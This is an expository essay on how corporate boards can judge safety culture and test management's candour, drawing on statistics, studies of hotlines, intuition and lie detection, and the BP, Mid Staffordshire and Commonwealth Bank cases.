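Companies count small injuries partly because disasters are too rare to be a useful measure. In nearly every year, good and bad companies alike have no explosions, so a board can learn little about process safety from the number of explosions.

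Suppose a company has launched 20 products that could each have caused a serious accident, and none has. To find out how high the risk might still be, let *p* be the chance of a serious event at each launch. If the launches are independent and equally risky, the chance of getting through all 20 without one is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual statistical convention is to keep every value of *p* that would produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time. The highest of these is:

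$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

After 20 clean launches, the record alone cannot rule out a 14% risk at each launch, or about one in seven, though it doesn't show that the risk is probably that high. A company with a 3.4% risk per launch, about one in thirty, would have an even chance of the same record, and few directors would knowingly accept that risk of disaster.

It takes 299 launches without a serious event to bring the upper bound below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between launches, but equipment ages and products become more powerful. If the next launch is riskier than the previous 20, the 14% figure is too low. The same arithmetic applies to refinery start-ups, spacecraft and new AI models.

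A director who hears that the company has never had a serious accident should ask how many times it could have had one. Earlier warning signs, such as leaks, failed alarms and near misses, are more useful evidence because they happen often enough to count. But a near miss is counted only if somebody reports it, so a low count may mean that work is safe or that people aren't reporting. The Baker Panel thought that BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses.

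### When more complaints are good news

Internal complaints have the same ambiguity. If calls to a company's hotline rise by half in a year, a director will naturally ask what has gone wrong. The accounting researchers Stubben and Welch (2020) had unusually good data for testing that reaction. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, they analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, on subjects including accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety. The reports dated from 2004 to 2017, according to NAVEX Global's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*.

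Companies with busier hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that more reports do not simply mean more wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier version of the study, covering more than 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The figures below compare companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one busier than five in six others.

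| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Companies with busier hotlines also did not face more complaints to regulators. Stubben and Welch argue that every company has problems, and that the number of reports mostly shows how many of them management hears about in time to act.

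The results are correlations, and the link to fewer lawsuits is modest. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and companies with weaker governance did use their hotlines less. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and has an interest in the finding. A finding about lawsuits may also not apply to explosions. Still, the study gives directors good reason not to treat a rise in complaints as bad news until they know more.

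The details can show why the number of reports rose. If the new reports come from a plant that had been silent for years, people there may have started to trust the system. If thirty reports describe the same stuck valves, workers trust the hotline but nobody is fixing the valves. A board could ask for the number of reports per 100 employees at each site, how long reviews took and how many complaints repeated an earlier one.

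Compliance officers said that many leadership teams had a stated "goal" of zero hotline reports (NAVEX Global, 2018). A company can easily reach that goal by never telling employees that the hotline exists.

### When pay depends on the number

A board that wants executives to take safety seriously may tie part of their bonus to a safety indicator. The argument for this seems strong, because if executives earn more for higher output and nothing for fewer accidents, their employees can infer that output matters more.

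People can improve an indicator without improving what it measures, and if a bonus depends on the indicator, they earn it either way. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the manager of the refinery with 20 recordable injuries and a rate of 1.0 gets a bonus if the rate falls to 0.8, which requires four fewer recorded injuries. He can prevent four accidents, or he can pressure the site clinic to treat four wounds as first aid, which keeps them out of the count. He can also promise every crew a cash prize for an injury-free month, so that anyone who reports a sprained back loses the prize for the whole crew. The board sees the same rate of 0.8 whichever method he uses to reach it.

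Workers respond to such pressure. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear being disciplined or losing incentives. That evidence concerns workers' rewards. Executives' bonuses may have weaker effects because executives rarely fill in accident forms themselves, though they set the targets for the people who do.

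Managers can manipulate other indicators too. A manager can reduce a backlog of overdue inspections by extending the deadlines, or by doing the 200 easy ones first and leaving the 10 that would require a shutdown. Before a climate survey, he can tell a crew that poor scores will bring in consultants. A bonus for fewer hotline calls would be worse than no bonus, because it would pay managers to keep warnings from the board.

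Boards can limit the damage by paying bonuses only for results that someone outside the manager's control has verified, such as repairs that an engineer from another site has inspected. They can also leave some figures out of the bonus so that no one earns money by changing them. Near-miss reports and climate scores are the obvious ones to leave out, because both depend on employees being candid.

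Even so, directors would be wrong to give up on crude measures. A bad indicator is much less dangerous when a board uses it to raise questions than when it treats it as a final judgment. A director who sees overdue inspections rise from 40 to 300 can ask which site has the most, how long the oldest has been overdue and what would have to stop for somebody to do it. She doesn't need a proven model linking overdue inspections to explosions to ask this. If the answers are vague, she has learned something she could not have learned from the figure alone.

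BP's experience suggests that this defence works only for directors who know what to ask. Before the Texas City explosion, the company was tracking overdue inspections, and management was reporting to a board committee on process safety. A director who had run a refinery might have asked for Texas City's backlog separately, and would have known what answer should reassure the board.

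## When a director's intuition about culture can be relied on

A former refinery manager on BP's board might have asked about Texas City's overdue inspections and been able to give no reason except that the safety report seemed too smooth. Directors often use this kind of feeling to judge culture, and few find out how often it is right.

### What directors say they notice

*Activating Culture and Ethics from the Boardroom* (Tapestry Networks, 2021) draws on interviews with about 40 directors, who together held almost 80 public company board seats. Tapestry, a firm that advises directors, did the study with LRN, which sells ethics and compliance services and gains if boards decide culture needs more attention. Tapestry kept the final say over the text. The interviews dealt mainly with ethics, though some directors brought up safety. The study reports what directors think of their own judgement,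 but nobody checked that judgement against events.

Most of the directors found culture hard to measure and feared that management's reports gave them an incomplete picture. They had plenty of figures but wanted more help interpreting them, and they often fell back on what the study calls "intuitive assessments". One director said, "I'm not sure you can measure culture without feeling it."

Most of the cues directors named came from watching executives. One director paid as much attention to how managers answered questions as to the answers, because few people are direct with a board. Another watched how the chief executive and the finance chief handled difficult trade-offs in board discussions. Others looked at how the chief executive treated the senior team. One thought it a good sign if the chief executive gave directors a presenter's contact details so that they could speak to the presenter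 without him. Another visited the company's shops unannounced, as a customer. Directors also had some feelings they couldn't link to a specific cue, and one advised colleagues not to dismiss whatever makes "the hairs on the back of your neck stand up".

These methods can fail even with the people directors meet most often. One director recalled a board that had to replace its chief executive after an ethical crisis. While choosing a successor, the directors discovered that the chief executive and the senior team "disliked each other immensely". None of the 12 directors had noticed. It is much harder for directors to judge the culture among night-shift workers at a refinery, whom they meet less often.

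A few of the directors trusted data more, and most of them had run ethics and compliance departments. They may know better than their colleagues which figures are informative, or they may trust data because it is a tool of their profession.

### Two conditions for a trustworthy hunch

Intuition, as the management scholars Erik Dane and Michael Pratt discussed it in 2007, is a fast judgement that people reach without conscious reasoning, by matching what they see to patterns they know from experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such judgements deserve trust. They mostly agreed, although they had expected not to because Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works and Kahneman had spent much of his studying intuition that fails.

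"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for relying on intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the same signs to come before the same outcomes, and the person must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. The paper also warns that how sure people feel is not a reliable guide to whether they are right.

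Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but going through particular cases with the researchers brought out a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Babies show infection in fairly consistent ways, and nurses soon learn from the blood test whether they were right.

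Kahneman's own intuition proved unreliable in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt strongly that he knew how the person would perform, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt confident about each new case after seeing the statistics, and he named this effect the illusion of validity. A director who meets an executive over dinner and feels that she knows what he is like is in a similar position, usually without any statistics to contradict her.

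Directors get very little feedback on their judgments of culture. Those in Tapestry's study held about two board seats each. If a director keeps each seat for seven years, she will serve on about six boards in 20 years, and most of those companies will probably have no disaster whatever their culture is like. The feedback she gets can also mislead her. If she feels comfortable about a dangerous company and it has no accident, she will conclude that she judged it correctly. If she feels uneasy and gets the relief valves replaced, her colleagues may take the absence of an accident as a sign that she worried over nothing.

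Cues also predict outcomes less reliably in a boardroom than on a hospital ward. Workers who doubt management's commitment to safety tend to have more injuries later, but a director mostly watches executives, and how an executive behaves in a meeting is a much weaker guide to how a crew behaves at night. Executives also know when directors are present, rehearse for it, and can learn which signs directors look for, whereas a burning building gives much the same warning signs whoever is watching.

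Some directors told Tapestry that long service gives them a "nose" for trouble. It gives them more practice at reading the same few people, but no feedback on whether their readings were correct.

Shepherd, Lou and Rudd (2024), in *Going with the gut*, are more favourable to intuition. They interviewed a top manager at each of 27 British firms about one successful and one failed strategic decision. In these accounts, intuition worked well when conditions were changing quickly and information was missing, which contradicts Kahneman and Klein's condition of regularity. Shepherd and colleagues suggest this may be because top managers often decide in teams, where colleagues can challenge a bad hunch.

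That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the managers' own accounts of their successes, and people easily remember a fast decision that worked out as good instinct. Eighteen of the 27 were chief executives and only two were chairs, so the study offers little evidence about outside directors. The managers were also describing decisions such as acquisitions, which usually make or lose money in the end, whereas a board's belief that the safety culture is sound may go untested for decades.

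The two papers agree about experience. In the interviews, intuition often failed when a firm entered a market its managers did not know. One chief executive said he relied on intuition when he was new to the job and naive, switched to analysis once he saw the gaps in his knowledge, and returned to intuition after 20 years. A director new to an industry may therefore feel as sure as an expert, because she does not yet know what she is missing.

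### What a director who has done the work can notice

A director who has run a similar operation comes much closer to meeting the two conditions. Before she joined the board, she learned the signs of danger in a job where she found out every week whether she had been right. When she reads "replacement plan in place" in a report on the imaginary refinery, she may know from experience that a plan with no date often means nobody has ordered the valves. She may also notice if the finance director answers a question about maintenance while the head of maintenance looks at the table, when another director might hear only a competent answer.

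Arthur Collins's experience of Medtronic's board meetings helped him notice what was missing from the agenda at Boeing, which is harder than spotting a fault in a report. But he raised the omission only after the second crash.

Experience in one setting can mislead people in another. A few of the signs that the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse from an adult ward could have misread them. A director who moves from oil to hospitals may make a similar mistake. For example, a sudden rise in reported near misses might be a good sign at the hospital even if it was a bad one at her old refinery.

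A board can question an uneasy director the way the researchers questioned the nurses. The chair can ask which moment in the meeting made her uneasy and where she has seen something similar before. If she says, "The last time I heard that answer, the inspections were two years late," the board has something to check. A director who can't explain her unease may still be right, since the nurses couldn't explain theirs at first either, but her colleagues have less reason to rely on it.

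### Why an honest manner proves little

Directors who look for evasive answers are partly trying to tell whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

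This seems to be partly because lies leave few visible traces. Most of the 158 possible signs researchers have examined had no link with lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one. Police officers detect lies no better than students, and people who feel confident in their verdict are no more accurate than people who don't.

People also judge honesty by the wrong signs. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) analysed 66 behaviours and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*, found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truthful people who did not. This is a problem for boards because few people become chief executive without seeming credible. The engineer who found the stuck valves might never have addressed a board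 before, and if she stammered, the directors could easily trust her less than the executive who reassured them.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the liar and the judge already knew each other. Their judges saw a stranger briefly and had to decide on the spot, whereas a director may have known an executive for years and can check his statements later. Directors could therefore do better than the judges' 54% accuracy. They could also do worse, because people tend to believe the person they are talking to, and directors talk with the chief executive often. Bond and DePaulo also found that people judged lies they could hear more accurately than lies they could only see, which suggests that directors should pay more attention to what an executive says than to his face.

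A larger problem is that executives who mislead a board about safety often believe what they are saying. BP's executives thought falling injury rates meant that their refineries were under control. Everyone who shortened the valve report at the imaginary refinery could have honestly defended their changes. Even a director who could detect every lie would have missed the problem in both cases, because the executives were mistaken, not lying.

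### How loyalty affects what directors notice

Marnet (2010), in *Bias in the boardroom*, argues that loyalty to the chief executive, deference to authority and the wish for consensus distort the judgement of even honest, capable directors. Boards often choose new members because they will fit in, which makes disagreement less likely. Marnet adds that people rarely see their own bias, and that those who suspect they are biased correct for it too little.

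He draws on decades of research in psychology and on his own observation of an organisation that nearly collapsed. He claims that bias is inevitable but does not measure how often boards go wrong in this way, so a chair can learn little from him about how large the bias is on her own board. He is more specific in criticising the usual independence tests, which check for financial and family ties. A director can pass them all and still find it painful to doubt a chief executive she likes and admires.

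Doubts are also risky to voice. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that saying someone has lied brands that person a liar, and the accuser may be wrong. A director who feels uneasy about a safety presentation faces a milder version of this risk, and may keep quiet until she is sure. Reassurance is easier to voice at once because it pleases everyone in the room. The discussion will therefore probably contain more reassurance than the directors privately feel.

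This bias gives a board some reason to take unease more seriously than comfort. If loyalty and good manners push directors towards approving of management, a director who feels uneasy anyway may have noticed a real problem. But her unease could also come from an executive's accent, nerves or weak slides, so it is a poor basis for judging the executive.

### How much a hunch should change a director's mind

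A simple calculation shows how little a weak signal tells a director. Suppose that one company in five of this kind has a bad safety culture, so a director starts with a 20% chance that hers does. Suppose also that she has good but not exceptional instincts. At a company with a bad culture she would feel uneasy 60% of the time, and at a company with a good one she would feel uneasy 40% of the time. If she now feels uneasy, the chance that the culture is bad is:

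$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.27$$

Among 100 such companies, she would feel uneasy about 12 of the 20 bad ones and 32 of the 80 good ones. Most of these hunches would be false alarms because good companies outnumber bad ones.

If a colleague of equal skill visits a different site, talks to different people and also feels uneasy, the chance rises from 27% to 36%. It rises much less if he saw the same presentation she did. Suppose that half the time he reacts as she did because they saw the same presentation, and that otherwise he judges independently. His agreement then raises the chance only to 30%.

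| What the directors noticed | Chance that the culture is bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One director feels uneasy | 27% |
| A second feels uneasy after the same presentation | 30% |
| A second feels uneasy after seeing different evidence | 36% |
| One director feels no unease | 14% |

These numbers are invented, but the difference they illustrate between shared and separate evidence may help to explain why the 12 directors missed the hostility in their own senior team. If each director had independently had a 60% chance of noticing it, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 60,000 times. It is far more likely that they all saw the same executives on their best behaviour, so their 12 impressions provided little more evidence than one.

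The last row of the table matters most for a board that feels comfortable. A director with these instincts who notices nothing wrong should still think there is a 14% chance that the culture is bad, which is more risk than most boards would accept of a relief valve failing.

The invented director is also better at this than the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies, who judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. Suppose a director with their skill thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive's assurance is a lie. If she watches him and decides that he is lying, the chance rises only to 23%, and if she decides that he is honest, it falls to 18%.

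### Using unease to decide where to look

Directors should still use a hunch this weak to choose what to investigate, because acting on it may take very little time. If a director is uneasy about maintenance and asks for the ten oldest overdue inspections, a false alarm wastes an hour or two of somebody's time. But directors should never use intuition to conclude that all is well, because people could die if a director is wrongly comfortable and decides that nobody needs to look.

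A director who senses a problem should ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on her feeling. If she asks "Are you comfortable with maintenance?", she has to rely on intuition again to judge the reply, whereas a list of inspections with dates can show that she was wrong. She can also ask for a list without accusing anyone, which makes it easier to speak up.

Directors can make their hunches more independent by gathering evidence separately. One might talk to the night shift while another reads exit interviews, and each can write down what worried them before they compare notes. If they talk first, the most senior or most confident director will probably shape what the others remember noticing. *Ethics, Culture, and Compliance Forum* (2021) describes a follow-up meeting that Tapestry held in July 2021, where one director said he asked internal auditors, who test the company's controls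 around the world, to tell him privately their impressions of the culture. The auditors' impressions may be no more accurate than his, but they are based on places he has not seen.

Directors could also be more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula for each clinician that copied how they weighed the test results. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, who applied their own rules unevenly. A board has too few outcomes to build such a formula, but its members can ask themselves the same few questions after every safety presentation, such as whether the person who does the work spoke, whether any answer lacked a date, and whether anyone described something that went badly.

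A written record would also supply some of the feedback that directors lack. A director might note in March that she distrusts the maintenance figures, and write down what she would expect to find if she were right. She can then compare her note with an engineer's inspection in June and test her judgment without waiting for an accident. After 20 or 30 such notes, she may find that she is good at spotting vague plans but poor at judging whether a chief executive is being frank.

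## How far a board can trust the chief executive's account

The chief executive's frankness matters a great deal to directors because he decides much of what they learn about the company. They would have to run the company themselves to verify everything he tells them, so they take most of it on trust.

Trust can also help a board get information. A chief executive who expects a fair hearing can mention a problem while it is small and he has no solution yet. If he expects blame, he will probably wait until he has a solution or an excuse. Suppose he learns that two relief valves have stuck at the imaginary refinery. A board he trusts to be fair might hear about it within a week, while a board he expects to blame him might read "replacement plan in place" three months later. But directors who trust him are less likely to wonder why they have heard no bad news.

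### Why a stricter board may hear less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira build a formal model of this problem. They start from the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and supervises him. Directors can use whatever he tells them for either purpose.

In this argument, the chief executive knows something about a project that the directors do not. If he tells them, they can give him the better advice he wants, but they can also supervise him more closely and may overrule him. A more independent board supervises harder, so he has more to lose by telling it. If the board is independent enough, he keeps the information to himself, and the directors can't advise or supervise him well. Shareholders may therefore do better with directors who are somewhat friendly to management.

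A much simplified version shows how sharp the change can be. Let *A* be the value to the chief executive of the board's advice, *L* his loss if the board overrules him, and *q* the chance that it will do so once it knows. He tells the board if:

$$A > qL$$

Suppose the board's advice is worth 10 to the chief executive, and he loses 40 if the board overrules him. He will tell the board about a problem only if *q*, the chance that it overrules him, is below 25%. He would therefore confide in a board with a *q* of 20%, but a board with a *q* of 60% would never hear about the problem and so couldn't overrule him. Strictness improves supervision only while *q* stays below 25%.

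The argument that a chief executive will tell a friendly board more assumes that he values the directors' advice, wants something different from what shareholders want, knows roughly how strict the board is, and holds information that directors cannot easily get elsewhere. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for safety. He may well want a director's opinion on an acquisition but see no use for a part-time director's views on relief valves. If he places almost no value on the directors' safety advice, he has little reason to share what he knows with even a friendly board. That is a reason to appoint directors who know the industry, since their advice on safety would be worth having.

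The chief executive also has to know about a problem before he can tell the board about it. At Boeing, middle managers handled many safety complaints that never reached the chief executive, and a friendlier board would not have changed that.

The assumption that matters most is his control over the information. If directors have another source, such as internal auditors or a safety officer who reports to them, he has to consider what happens if they find out. Let *d* be the chance that they discover a problem he has hidden, and *C* what the discovery would cost him. He now tells the board if:

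$$A + dC > qL$$

With the strict board, *qL* is 24. If the chief executive would lose 50 by being found out, he will tell even that board about the problem once its chance of discovering it exceeds 28%. So a board can be strict and still be told about problems if it is good at finding them itself. A strict board that relies entirely on the chief executive is in the worst position.

Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with the dual system, in which a separate supervisory board oversees the managers. Splitting the jobs of adviser and supervisor might ease the chief executive's dilemma, but only if he believes that what he tells his advisers will not reach his supervisors. They use a mathematical model to explain why a self-interested chief executive might keep quiet, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

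### Agents and stewards

How far a board can trust the chief executive's account depends partly on what he wants. Agency theory, best known from a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, assumes he will pursue his own interests at the shareholders' expense unless somebody monitors him or his pay gives him a reason not to. Stewardship theory, which Lex Donaldson and James Davis put forward in 1991, assumes he wants the company to do well and does his best work when the board gives him discretion.

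If a warning about faulty valves never reached the board, an agency theorist would suspect that management had hidden it and would want more monitoring. A stewardship theorist would worry that more monitoring might alienate a manager who was already trying to fix the valves.

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Moderated-Trust Governance Theory* (University of Pretoria, 2018), Mthombeni argues that both views are unrealistic because they assume that more trust must mean less distrust. He treats trust and distrust as separate, and proposes that boards work best when both are high. For example, a director can be confident that the chief executive wants the valves replaced and still doubt that anyone has replaced them.

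Mthombeni developed the idea from case studies of two insurers and two banks, and he was interested in companies in financial distress. Four cases are too few to establish that the theory holds for boards in general, let alone on questions of safety, though they can make it plausible.

Separating the chief executive's motives from his knowledge is useful because neither agency theory nor stewardship theory deals well with honest mistakes, such as BP's reliance on injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. A chief executive who wanted only the company's good could have made the same mistake, so a director who trusts his motives still needs to ask how he knows that what he reports is true.

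### When directors disagree with the chief executive

*Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, by Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues, found that disagreement with management can make outside directors less likely to ask hard questions. Companies appoint these directors partly because they will see things differently from management, and hope that this will lead to harder questions.

The researchers studied five Australian financial institutions, including three credit unions. Two of the researchers filmed seven board meetings, totaling more than 17 hours, and the team interviewed 39 outside directors and five executives. In the recordings, they found 16 substantial disagreements with the chief executive, which lasted a little over eight minutes on average. They then examined whether directors kept asking the chief executive for information or gave up.

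At a company identified as Echo, the chair rejected the chief executive's explanation for poor results. Directors argued for nearly half an hour, two of them visibly withdrew, and the board settled nothing. One director called the chair "a bulldozer". At another company, Delta, the chair did too little, and a director said that "no one wants to really raise things". At Bravo, the chief executive wanted to hire a controversial consultant. Every director took part in the 24-minute discussion, and the board reached an agreement with him. The chairs at Bravo and two other companies asked each director for a view, summed up the views and initially held back their own.

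Veltrop and colleagues then surveyed 310 outside directors of 64 Dutch boards, along with their chief executives. The results supported the pattern in the videos. Disagreement with the chief executive could reduce directors' monitoring of him, but less so when the chair drew people into the discussion. The researchers attribute this to psychological safety, the confidence that colleagues will not embarrass or punish someone for speaking up.

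The Australian companies had asked for a review of their boards, so they may have been unusually willing to hear criticism. The disagreements were mostly about strategy, money and operations. The survey shows an association, and a board that already works well may make its chair look good. But the findings suggest that a harsh atmosphere can silence directors as well as the chief executive, which Adams and Ferreira's model leaves out. An uneasy director at Echo might have had good reason to doubt a safety report and still have decided it was not worth another quarrel.

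The directors at Bravo kept questioning the chief executive, and the chair was not "friendly" in Adams and Ferreira's sense of being lenient towards management. A board can supervise closely and still be a place where people admit to problems, and the chair seems to bear most of the responsibility for that.

### Trust and checking in hospitals

English hospitals had plenty of formal supervision when serious failures of care came to light at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. A public inquiry later found that the trust's board was "distanced from reality". The regulator had rated the hospital "good" based on a self-assessment. When the figures showed high death rates, the board attributed them to errors in how staff coded the data.

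For *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, Millar, Freeman and Mannion (2015) interviewed 10 people who influenced patient safety policy in England, most of them from government departments, regulators and other health bodies. Their accounts suggested that it is dangerous for oversight to focus too narrowly on measuring risk. They also suggested that a good board needs relationships in which people trust each other enough to talk, and that it needs to compare several kinds of intelligence, including soft intelligence, the informal knowledge from conversation and observation that no formal metric captures.

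The sample was small, and only four of the 10 participants had sat on a healthcare board. The participants gave informed opinions about what works, but the study did not compare safer and less safe hospitals. Millar and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked better performance to boards that combined high trust between executives and non-executives with robust measurement of quality and safety. That finding is consistent with Mthombeni's proposal.

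The term "conditional trust" comes from the sociologists Patrick Brown and Michael Calnan, who suggested it for clinicians. People earn this trust, and those who give it keep questioning whether they should. Data help by making clinical work visible, provided managers don't use the figures as a threat. The board at Mid Staffordshire had figures that should have shaken its trust, but it found a reason to discount them.

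### Commonwealth Bank

The fullest account of a board that trusted management too easily is about Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, which had come through the 2008 financial crisis well. In 2017 AUSTRAC, the government agency that polices money laundering, sued the bank over breaches of the law. This followed several other scandals, such as the sale of insurance with an outdated definition of a heart attack.

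The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry that August. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel had a little over six months to produce *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018). They and their staff read board and committee papers and minutes, interviewed directors and employees at several levels, studied particular incidents and surveyed the workforce.

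The panel concentrated on non-financial risk, meaning the risk of failed processes, broken rules and improper conduct. Banks find it harder to measure than the risk that borrowers will not repay, and, like process safety risk at a refinery, it may cost nothing for years. The bank had suffered no large losses from it, and the panel thought this was one reason warnings about it were easy to miss.

The board met about once a month, and its main committees met eight or nine times a year. Its internal audit unit had found the money-laundering problem and reported it three times, each time with a "Red" rating, which it reserved for the most serious weaknesses.

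| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | First Red audit report on money-laundering controls |
| 2015 | Second Red report finds that an issue from 2013 "has not progressed" because nobody owned it |
| August 2015 | The audit committee discusses the second report but does not formally refer it to the risk committee |
| September 2016 | Third Red report finds significant issues from both earlier audits still unaddressed |
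| November 2016 | Reports to the risk committee rank money-laundering compliance as the bank's top operational risk |
| 2017 | AUSTRAC sues |

Members of the audit committee did not routinely receive the Red reports and, apart from the chair, rarely if ever asked for them. They relied on a summary that the chair and the internal auditor presented. The managers responsible for the problems did not normally have to appear to explain them. The committee also did not approve extensions when managers missed their deadlines, though a significant number of audit issues had their deadlines postponed at least twice. Risk committee members who did not also sit on the audit committee could not remember receiving the Red reports on money laundering.

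The audit committee's chair was diligent, met the auditors before each meeting and knew the subject well. But Laker and colleagues thought this arrangement weakened the committee, because the other directors relied on his knowledge instead of asking their own questions. On the risk committee, some people felt that the chair and the chief risk officer, both experts mainly in financial risk, had held "the real meeting" before the committee met.

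Management sometimes gave the board a rosier account than the facts supported. In one update, managers told the audit committee essentially only the good parts of an outside review of the bank's controls. In another, they reassured the risk committee that a compliance process was largely working, based on a single example. Yet the panel found no systemic problem with managers' candour with the board. Much of the bad news was available in a document that directors could have requested.

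Trust partly explains why they did not ask. Laker and colleagues described a belief throughout the bank that it was well run, conservative and well-intentioned. Years of high profits and good overall customer satisfaction scores supported this belief, and the board received no figures on customer complaints. Directors and executives said there was too little challenge in the boardroom, where an optimistic and very clever executive team could be intimidating. People described the audit committee as "slick" and "world class". The panel accepted that directors must place a high degree of trust in executives, but said directors should keep testing that trust with figures and questions. It contrasted the bank's "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that it credited with improving safety in other industries.

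The regulator, APRA, added A$1 billion to the minimum capital the bank had to hold, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). MinterEllison's *Final APRA report into CBA culture released* (2018) reported that the panel made 35 recommendations. In a legally enforceable undertaking, Commonwealth Bank (2018) promised a plan within 60 days that would name the executive accountable for each action. An independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months on whether the bank was carrying out the plan. APRA would therefore not rely on the bank's own account of its improvement, which the directors had been accepting.

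Some changes came before the final report. A new chair took over in 2017, and directors began to receive full Red reports and spend longer on them. Several directors described their new approach as "don't tell me, show me". Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had completed the plan, after 13 reports by the reviewer, Promontory. The chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank still had to demonstrate that the changes would last. Completing every recommendation is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence that people behave differently when nobody is reviewing them.

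The panel already knew which risks had turned into scandals, so its account makes the warnings look clearer than they would have in 2015. But it also compared the audit committee with those of other banks and found that leaving the Red reports unread was "well below industry practice".

The bank's directors were friendly to management by most standards, but they did not get the candour that friendliness is supposed to bring. This suggests that a board should not assume it is hearing everything because relations are good. It doesn't refute Adams and Ferreira, who claim only that friendliness can be beneficial, and the executives probably had little wish for the board's advice on money-laundering controls.

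### What a test of trust looks like

Advice from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), the country's membership body for directors, closely matches the panel's conclusion. Its *Governing organisational culture* tells directors to "regularly test the trust they necessarily place in the CEO", but leaves them to work out how. It lists warning signs, including a poor flow of bad news and a boardroom that feels "comfortable", and suggests asking how often the board rejects or substantially revises management's proposals.

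Directors could start with how bad news reached them. The company secretary can list the ten most serious problems of the past two years and note who told the board about each, and how long after management knew. If directors heard about most of them from a regulator, an auditor or a newspaper, the chief executive is a poor source of bad news, whatever his reasons. At Boeing, a director forwarded press coverage of the software system to the chief executive, who should have been the one informing the board. A long delay may also mean that the chief executive heard late himself, in which case the fault is in how problems are reported to him.

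Directors can compare what the chief executive assured them of a year ago with what has happened since. The assurance has to be specific enough to be proved false, such as "we will replace both valves by June" rather than "safety comes first". Someone outside the chief executive's control then checks a sample of these assurances. At Commonwealth Bank, internal auditors reopened many issues because the solutions had not worked. By counting the reopened issues, directors could have judged how far to trust a report that an issue was closed.

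A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much a board could learn from such a record. Suppose a reliable chief executive's assurances prove correct 95% of the time and an unreliable one's 70% of the time, and that directors begin with no idea which kind they have.

| Result of checking ten assurances | Chance that the chief executive is reliable |
|---|---|
| No checks made | 50% |
| All ten held up | 95% |
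| Nine held up | 72% |
| Eight held up | 24% |

Even an unreliable chief executive can be right most of the time, so directors who rely on a general impression could easily think well of him. Counting how many of his assurances proved correct helps them distinguish him from a reliable one. The calculation treats each assurance as independent, and the board would learn much less from ten promises about the same project. Directors should also choose the sample themselves and include assurances about dull subjects as well as closely watched ones.

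Finally, a director can ask to speak to the head of safety, or to an engineer, without the chief executive present. Laker and colleagues reported that bank risk committees in Europe and the United States met their anti-money-laundering officers or cyber security experts to get information that management had not filtered. One director who spoke to Tapestry thought well of chief executives who made such contact easy. If the chief executive refuses, or insists on sending someone to take notes, the board should want to know why. Agreement proves less than refusal, especially if the chief executive picks the person the director talks to.

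Many executives, and some directors, will object that this checking destroys the trust it is meant to test. Millar and colleagues argue that relying heavily on checking can erode the goodwill that long working relationships depend on. A chief executive who finds a director questioning his staff the week after a disagreement will reasonably feel accused.

A chief executive has much less reason to feel accused if the board checks his safety assurances every year, whoever holds the job and however well things are going. Outside auditors examine a company's accounts annually, and few finance directors take offence. Routine checks also protect an honest chief executive, because ten assurances that held up are better evidence of his reliability than how much the directors like him. If directors lose confidence in his candour, as OpenAI's did before they dismissed their chief executive in 2023,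 a record of past checks would give them firmer grounds for acting than an impression.

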